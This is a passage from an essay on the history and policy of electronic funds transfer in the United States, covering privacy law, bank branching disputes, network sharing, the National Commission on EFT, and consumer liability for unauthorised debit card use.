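Statists and libertarians can partly agree about access to records. An official who wants to catch tax evaders can accept having to ask a judge first, and that would satisfy many civil libertarians. But they conflict over whether the records should exist at all. The state cannot subpoena a record that nobody kept, so the Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to keep everyone's records in advance. A strict libertarian would want the bank to delete the details of a payment as soon as the customer can no longer dispute it. Under the 1978 rules, that could be about 60 days after the statement, far less than the five years the Act requires. Early deletion would hurt some customers, such as those who later need to prove a payment in a tax dispute, so a neopopulist might prefer to let each customer decide.

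The systems and libertarian positions conflict over how to identify people. As Armer explained, a computer combining two files cannot determine with certainty whether Bill Jones and William E. Jones are the same man, especially if the addresses differ. An engineer would solve this by giving everyone a single number, such as the Social Security number, which would prevent some harmful mix-ups. A civil libertarian would oppose the number because it makes it easy to compile a complete dossier on anyone.

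Holders of the private enterprise position may take either side. In *Shultz*, the bankers sued alongside civil libertarians, partly because record-keeping cost them money. A bank that can make money from its records has much less reason to object to keeping them.

### Privacy after 1978

The National Commission made 19 recommendations on privacy, but Vidan argues that it turned the public's fear of the "databank" into a technical matter. OTA found in 1982 that the two 1978 acts reflected only a few of these recommendations. No existing law dealt with using EFT systems for surveillance. A bill introduced in the 1979–1980 Congress would have tightly restricted this use, but it did not pass. OTA also expected mistakes about people to become harder to correct, because wrong information would spread faster than the corrections. It did not think EFT would necessarily be less fair to any group as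 long as people could still choose other ways to pay.

Kling later paid more attention to companies' own reasons for collecting data. In *How the Marriage of Management and Computing Intensifies the Struggle*, a 1993 working draft, Kling and Jonathan Allen asked why some firms collect far more personal data than others. They thought the usual explanation, that large organisations deal with many strangers and have to find out whom they can trust, was incomplete because firms in similar circumstances behaved differently. They pointed to "information capitalism", in which managers and analysts who are trained in data-intensive methods, and whose careers reward using them, look for new ways to profit from information. They regarded point-of-sale terminals and teller machines as visible byproducts of this.

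Kling and Allen's main example was Marketplace: Household, a database of more than 120 million Americans that the software company Lotus planned to sell on compact disc. Lotus withdrew it in 1991 after more than 30,000 complaints. No bank or tax office needed this product to check on its own clients, so the example supports their argument that the older explanation was incomplete. It does not establish their broader prediction that the number and kind of analysts in a firm explain its use of surveillance better than the uncertainty it faces. Testing that would require comparing many firms, and they mostly offered illustrations. Still, their argument exposes a gap in Armer's. He trusted bankers because he thought only the government would want to watch people, but a company may want to know about its customers' purchases simply to sell them more.

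In 2021, Dutton judged that the tradeoffs Kling had described in his 1976 report were now "being played out". He noted that teller machines had at first, unexpectedly, increased privacy by encouraging people to use cash. This fits Armer's point that cash has to be common to be private. Dutton writes that the benefit ended once people could be tracked quite accurately through their withdrawals, although a withdrawal shows only where someone was and how much she took out, not what she bought. He thought the pandemic had done more lasting damage to privacy by encouraging people to stop using cash altogether.

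The rule in *Miller*, part of the third-party doctrine, still applies to bank records. Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) describes the doctrine by quoting the Supreme Court's 1979 statement that people have "no legitimate expectation of privacy" in what they voluntarily hand to others. So federal investigators do not ordinarily need a warrant to see someone's bank statements, though they have to follow the 1978 act.

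The Court narrowed the third-party doctrine for phones in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), holding that police carry out a search when they obtain a phone's location history from a company such as Google. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that only about two hours of data were at issue, and that the government argued that Chatrie had chosen to share them. The majority replied that "[t]he point of carrying smartphones is to use what is on them". Brennan had made a similar point about bank accounts fifty years earlier. NC Criminal Law concludes that the decision casts serious doubt on the doctrine for digital information.

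*Chatrie* did not decide whether this reasoning extends to payments. Under *Miller*, the police can get bank records of card payments without a warrant, but these records also show where the customer was at a particular minute. A court could still treat them differently from phone location data, since Google's system could record a phone's position every two minutes, while card payments are recorded only when someone uses the card.

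## Who should run electronic payment, and how fast it should come

In the mid-1970s nobody knew who would run electronic payment networks. At a conference in October 1974, George Mitchell of the Federal Reserve Board asked whether the law should let banks build point-of-sale systems together, and whether it should restrict where they put terminals and what customers could do there. His remarks open the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *The Economics of a National Electronic Funds Transfer System* (1974). Mitchell complained that rival firms' efforts to win or hold a position had already delayed important trials, and he expected legislators to settle the matter eventually. In 1978 Kling analysed these "market arrangements" by relating them to the values of the parties concerned.

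### Terminals and branches

A national bank could open branches only where its home state let state banks open them, and some states, such as Illinois, allowed hardly any. Federal law defined a branch as a place where a bank receives deposits, pays checks or lends money. In January 1974 a savings and loan association in Lincoln, Nebraska, put terminals in two Hinky Dinky supermarkets, where its customers could deposit and withdraw money. Savings and loan associations had their own federal regulator, which permitted the experiment, and commercial banks wanted the same freedom.

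That December, James Smith, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, ruled that neither teller machines nor point-of-sale terminals were branches. As Vidan explains, this freed them from several regulations, including limits on interstate banking. Large banks welcomed the ruling because a terminal costs far less than a building and its staff. Small banks saw that a city bank could now collect deposits in every town without opening offices there. Their trade association sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court in Washington held that a terminal where customers deposit or withdraw money is a branch. The judges were interpreting the statute and did not decide whether limits on branches were wise. In 1996, Congress excluded teller machines from the legal definition of a branch.

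Both groups of banks were defending their profits, so the private enterprise position gives no way to decide which should have won. A neopopulist could also take either side. A terminal at the supermarket is convenient, but a bank that has terminals may close the local office where customers can talk to someone. *The Finicky Computer, the Paperless Telex and the Fallible Swiss* (Budnitz, 1984), a law review article that uses Kling's positions, gives the example of Citibank, which for a time made customers with less than $5,000 on deposit use machines for routine transactions and later called the policy a mistake.

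### Whether rivals should share

Mitchell thought banks would have to cooperate on point-of-sale systems. His staff estimated that the switching computer would cost about $1 million to develop and, with its communication lines, $500,000 a year to run. A medium-sized system, including terminals and the banks' own equipment, would probably cost more than $4 million to develop.

Suppose the owners want to recover $4 million over five years, ignoring interest. They need $800,000 a year for that and $500,000 for the switch, or $1.3 million in all. If each electronic payment saves them 10 cents compared with a check, they need 13 million payments a year, or five a week from each of 50,000 households. In an area of 250,000 households, a bank with a fifth of the customers would have to persuade every one of them to make five electronic payments a week. If all the banks shared the system, a fifth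 of all households would be enough.

A bank acting alone would do worse than this, because the shop and the customer usually have different banks. If shops and households choose their banks independently, a bank with a fifth of each would handle both sides of only 4 percent of purchases. Mitchell said no one could expect a merchant to keep a separate terminal for every bank.

A network that every bank in a region owns has no local competitor, and its owners can agree on fees or keep others out. Antitrust lawyers could quote Judge Charles Wyzanski's opinion in *United States v. United Shoe Machinery* (1953) that creativity in business is "best nourished by multiple centers of activity". Nebraska and Iowa nevertheless required banks to share terminals. This helped small banks, which could not afford their own, but it also reduced the reward for building a system first. Uncertainty about how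 courts would apply the existing rules also led Credit Systems, Inc., a regional association of banks, to abandon a debit card scheme.

Savings banks and savings and loan associations, known as thrifts, competed with commercial banks for household deposits. They were already fighting over access to the Federal Reserve's clearing facilities, which they could use only through a commercial bank. Mitchell defended this "pass-through" arrangement because it left competition between the two industries unchanged until Congress decided which payment services thrifts could offer. In California, a data centre that kept accounts for many thrifts wanted to collect payment tapes directly from the Federal Reserve, while the money still moved through commercial banks. The automated clearing houses' rules did not appear to allow this. The pass-through arrangement was neutral only in a narrow sense, because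 it made thrifts depend on their competitors.

These disputes support Budnitz's complaint that electronic banking was "vastly more complicated" than Kling's positions suggest. All banks want EFT to be profitable, but a bank that hopes to run its own network wants the opposite rules from one that needs to join someone else's.

### Whether government should operate any of it

Mitchell, a central banker at the Federal Reserve, named five possible owners of a point-of-sale system: a group of banks, one dominant bank, an independent company, the Federal Reserve itself, and unregulated businesses such as credit card companies. He had "no problem with this list" as long as regulation, competition or public participation protected service, convenience and cost.

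Dee Hock, who ran the bank card company that took the name Visa in 1976, was less accommodating. His paper for the same conference, *EFTS or EVE*, defined banking as the custody, loan, exchange or issue of whatever people customarily use to measure equivalent value. He expected this to be electronic data, so he thought bankers should ask whether they could offer a complete electronic means of exchange that merchants and consumers would come to depend on. He opposed tying such a system to the existing arrangements for clearing payments between banks or to help from the Federal Reserve.

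One practical argument for Hock's side was that the Federal Reserve did not then charge its member banks for each payment it cleared, so a private network would have had to compete with a free service. (It began charging in 1981, under a law Congress passed in 1980.) A libertarian would add that a government operator would hold records of private payments. Mitchell answered that the Federal Reserve kept only what it needed to settle with banks and correct mistakes, and only for as long as that took. But a later board could change this policy. A statist could reply that private owners had little reason to connect a remote bank with few customers, whereas the Federal Reserve already delivered payments to any bank in the country.

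The National Commission on Electronic Fund Transfers mostly sided with private operators in October 1977. It recommended that government not run point-of-sale switches, that terminals face lighter rules than branches, and that banks share networks where this helped competition, but not be required to share in general. The argument about public operation continued, and in 2023 the Federal Reserve opened FedNow, a service for instant payments between accounts that competes with a network owned by large banks.

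### The case for waiting

Smith's ruling on terminals came only weeks after Congress had created the Commission. Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, thought the Commission should finish its study before banks changed the payment system, and early in 1975 he introduced a bill for a moratorium on EFT. He feared that the change might be irreversible once banks had installed the terminals. Kraemer and Colton, whom Budnitz quotes, later gave an economic reason for this, writing that the size of the investments "will generate resistance to future change".

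Banks, the Comptroller and the director of the Washington Consumers Union opposed the bill. Thomas Bomar, chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated savings and loan associations, called it bad for consumers, competition, small business, progress and home finance. Most witnesses argued that the Commission would have no data to study unless the experiments continued. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard professor who had consulted on a study of EFT for the National Science Foundation, objected that the bill covered "any kind of device operating on the basis of electronic impulses", which would include the telephone. He called an unenforceable ban a fraud on the public, though "a pious fraud perhaps". The bill died in committee.

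Oettinger's objection was sound but easy to meet, because Proxmire could have limited the bill to the terminals that Smith had just exempted. The argument that the Commission needed evidence from trials is harder to answer, because nobody could learn from a plan whether customers would lose track of their spending or how often a network would fail. But the banks chose what to test, and they chose services they hoped to sell. A trial of supermarket terminals shows how many people use them and what each transaction costs, but not what happens to people who prefer checks once most of their neighbours have stopped writing them. Proxmire's opponents were right that the Commission needed trials, but their argument supported small trials that a bank could undo, and the Comptroller's ruling did not limit banks to those.

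### The Commission and its letters

The Commission did not meet until February 1976. All but one of its 26 members were men. The members came from banking, retailing and regulatory agencies such as the Federal Reserve, and some were designated to represent the public, including the chairman, William Widnall, a former Republican congressman from New Jersey. Jack Benton, the executive director, was 33 and had managed the introduction of EFT systems. Senators questioned him about a possible conflict of interest if he meant to return to the industry. At first the members could not agree on whether they were allowed to say who should own a national payment system, because Congress had told them to preserve competition among financial institutions.

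Almost nobody outside these industries had written to the Commission before November 1976. Then Louise Cook wrote in an Associated Press story that it was "your turn to tell the government what you think", and gave a deadline of November 18, about ten days away. Vidan could not establish where Cook got the deadline. More than 6,000 letters followed, along with petitions bearing some 13,000 signatures. Nearly all the letters were misaddressed to 100 Connecticut Avenue instead of 1000, and the Commission's consultant, Larry Schwartz, used this mistake to trace them to the story. Many writers were angry that the Commission, created in 1974, was giving them ten days to respond.

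The letters are better evidence of what worried people about EFT than of how many Americans opposed it. One story prompted them, local editors gave it headlines such as "Would you trust an all-computer bank?", and contented readers had little reason to write. Some writers had tried to get a bank to correct a computer's mistake. Many kept their cancelled checks as their own record and did not trust the bank's.

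Schwartz billed for 52 hours and analyzed a third of the letters, so he can have spent little more than a minute and a half on each. He separated rational objections from "visceral" ones. Vidan finds that the rational objections included not only privacy and hidden costs but also the wish to stop a payment and even an "aesthetic pleasure" in cash and checks, while he classed fear of oppressive government and dislike of dealing with computers as visceral. She argues that the sorting took the arrival of EFT for granted. The list fits her argument well, since designers could meet every rational concern, except perhaps the love of paper, by changing the system, while several of the visceral ones were reasons not to have it. How much Schwartz's report mattered is less clear, since the Commission's members had industry ties and a favorable view of EFT before he began.

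### How the public could learn

In his 1978 article, Kling discusses the pace of EFT together with how people could learn about the social qualities of different arrangements. The two are related because introducing EFT quickly leaves little time to learn from the first systems before others copy them.

Budnitz cites the article's closing pages on the "tyranny of small decisions". The phrase comes from the economist Alfred Kahn, who used it in 1966 to describe how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger railway. Each traveller who drove or flew in good weather made a sensible choice, but together those choices ended a service that travellers might have paid to keep for bad weather. Budnitz applies the idea to firms that adopt technology one piece at a time to cut their own costs, without considering the costs to everyone else.

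His best illustration concerns stopped checks. A customer has a legal right to stop a check if she gives her bank a reasonable opportunity to act. Clerks who searched by hand could usually find the check even if she got a digit wrong, because they also had its date, number and payee. Many banks then programmed their computers to search only by account number and exact amount. In *Poullier v. Nacua Motors* (1981), a New York customer reported a check for $4,247.65 as $4,287.65. The bank paid it, and the court sided with the bank because computers are "quite finicky". That year a Pennsylvania court ruled the other way in a case about a 50-cent error, holding that a bank that chose this method had to bear its risks. Six states and the District of Columbia had amended their laws to require a more exact description, but the New York customer lost her right without any such change in the law, because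 her bank had bought a cheaper way to search.

To learn about electronic payment, the public therefore needs a description of the alternatives as well as a record of what banks have installed. Kling set up a "design space" in his 1979 paper to describe them, so that he could examine what he called the "social textures" of different arrangements. The disputes above can illustrate how such a space works, although the dimensions here are not Kling's. Mitchell's five owners, three rules on sharing (compulsory, voluntary or forbidden), two on location (wherever a bank likes, or only where it may open a branch) and two on timing (instant or delayed payment) give 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 combinations. Some make no sense, such as a joint system of banks that are forbidden to share, but dozens remain, and a country that tries three or four of them learns little about the others.

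The space also helps in choosing trials. If one town has instant payment on a shared network and another has delayed payment on a single bank's network, nobody can tell which difference made customers happier. Changing one dimension at a time would make the cause easier to identify. It would not settle whose happiness should count. Banks also had no reason to pay for a trial of an arrangement they did not want.

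### Who pays when a thief uses the card

Congress made one of these choices for the whole country in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of November 1978, which set how much a customer can lose when someone else uses their debit card without permission. The amount depends on how soon the customer reports the problem. For credit cards, a 1970 law had already limited the holder's loss from unauthorised use to $50.

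If a customer tells the bank within two business days of learning that her card is missing, she loses at most $50. If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500, including no more than $50 from the first two days. If she does not report an unauthorised withdrawal within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it, there is no limit on her loss from withdrawals made after that deadline and before she reports. To hold her liable for losses due to her delay, the bank must prove that an earlier report would have prevented them.

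Suppose a thief takes $2,000 in all, and the bank can prove this wherever it needs to.

| What happens | Debit card holder loses | Credit card holder loses |
|---|---:|---:|
| She reports the missing card within two business days | $50 | $50 |
| She reports after a week; the thief took $1,900 in the first two business days and $100 later | $150 | $50 |
| She reports after a week; the thief took $300 in the first two business days and $1,700 later | $500 | $50 |
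| She overlooks a $20 withdrawal on a statement; the thief takes the other $1,980 after the 60 days | $2,000 | $50 |

The same dollar limits apply today, although $50 now buys about a fifth of what it did in 1978. Visa and Mastercard now generally promise that holders of either kind of card will pay nothing for unauthorised purchases. These promises have exceptions, and the companies can change them because they are the companies' own rules.

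Kling later wrote that large banks had been "largely successful" in weakening the protection for debit cards, citing his own 1983 paper comparing EFT with computers in schools. The table shows that debit cards did have weaker protection. Banks could say that a customer who risks $500 will report a theft sooner. That is true, but it also applies to credit cards, and Congress had capped the customer's liability for those at $50. A debit card holder is also worse off during a dispute, because the thief has taken her money rather than the bank's.

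The word "largely" is harder to defend. Before the act, no federal statute limited a debit card holder's losses. Under the act, the bank cannot charge her more for being careless, even if she wrote her identification number on the card. A bank lobby that was getting most of what it wanted would have been very unlikely to accept that rule. The gap between the two cards is good evidence that debit card holders got a worse deal, but it does not show how much the banks' lobbying contributed.

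### How fast it came

Electronic payments were still less than half of one percent of US payments by number in 1983, but they were a far larger share by value because of wire transfers between banks. Most of the payments that the forecasters had in mind, for wages, groceries and mortgages, were still made by cash and check.

Waiting for the Commission's report would have delayed EFT by about two and a half years, from early 1975 to October 1977. Electronic payments were still so few six years after the report that a moratorium would have done the public little harm. Their small number also weakens Proxmire's case, since the country had not rushed into a system it could not leave. It had still made some lasting choices. For example, Congress set the scale of losses for debit cards before most Americans had ever paid with one.

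Dutton says that even correct forecasts often come true a decade or two late, citing video telephones, which companies were selling in the early 1970s. Retail payment took about that long to change, and Americans first spent more with credit and debit cards than with checks in 2004.
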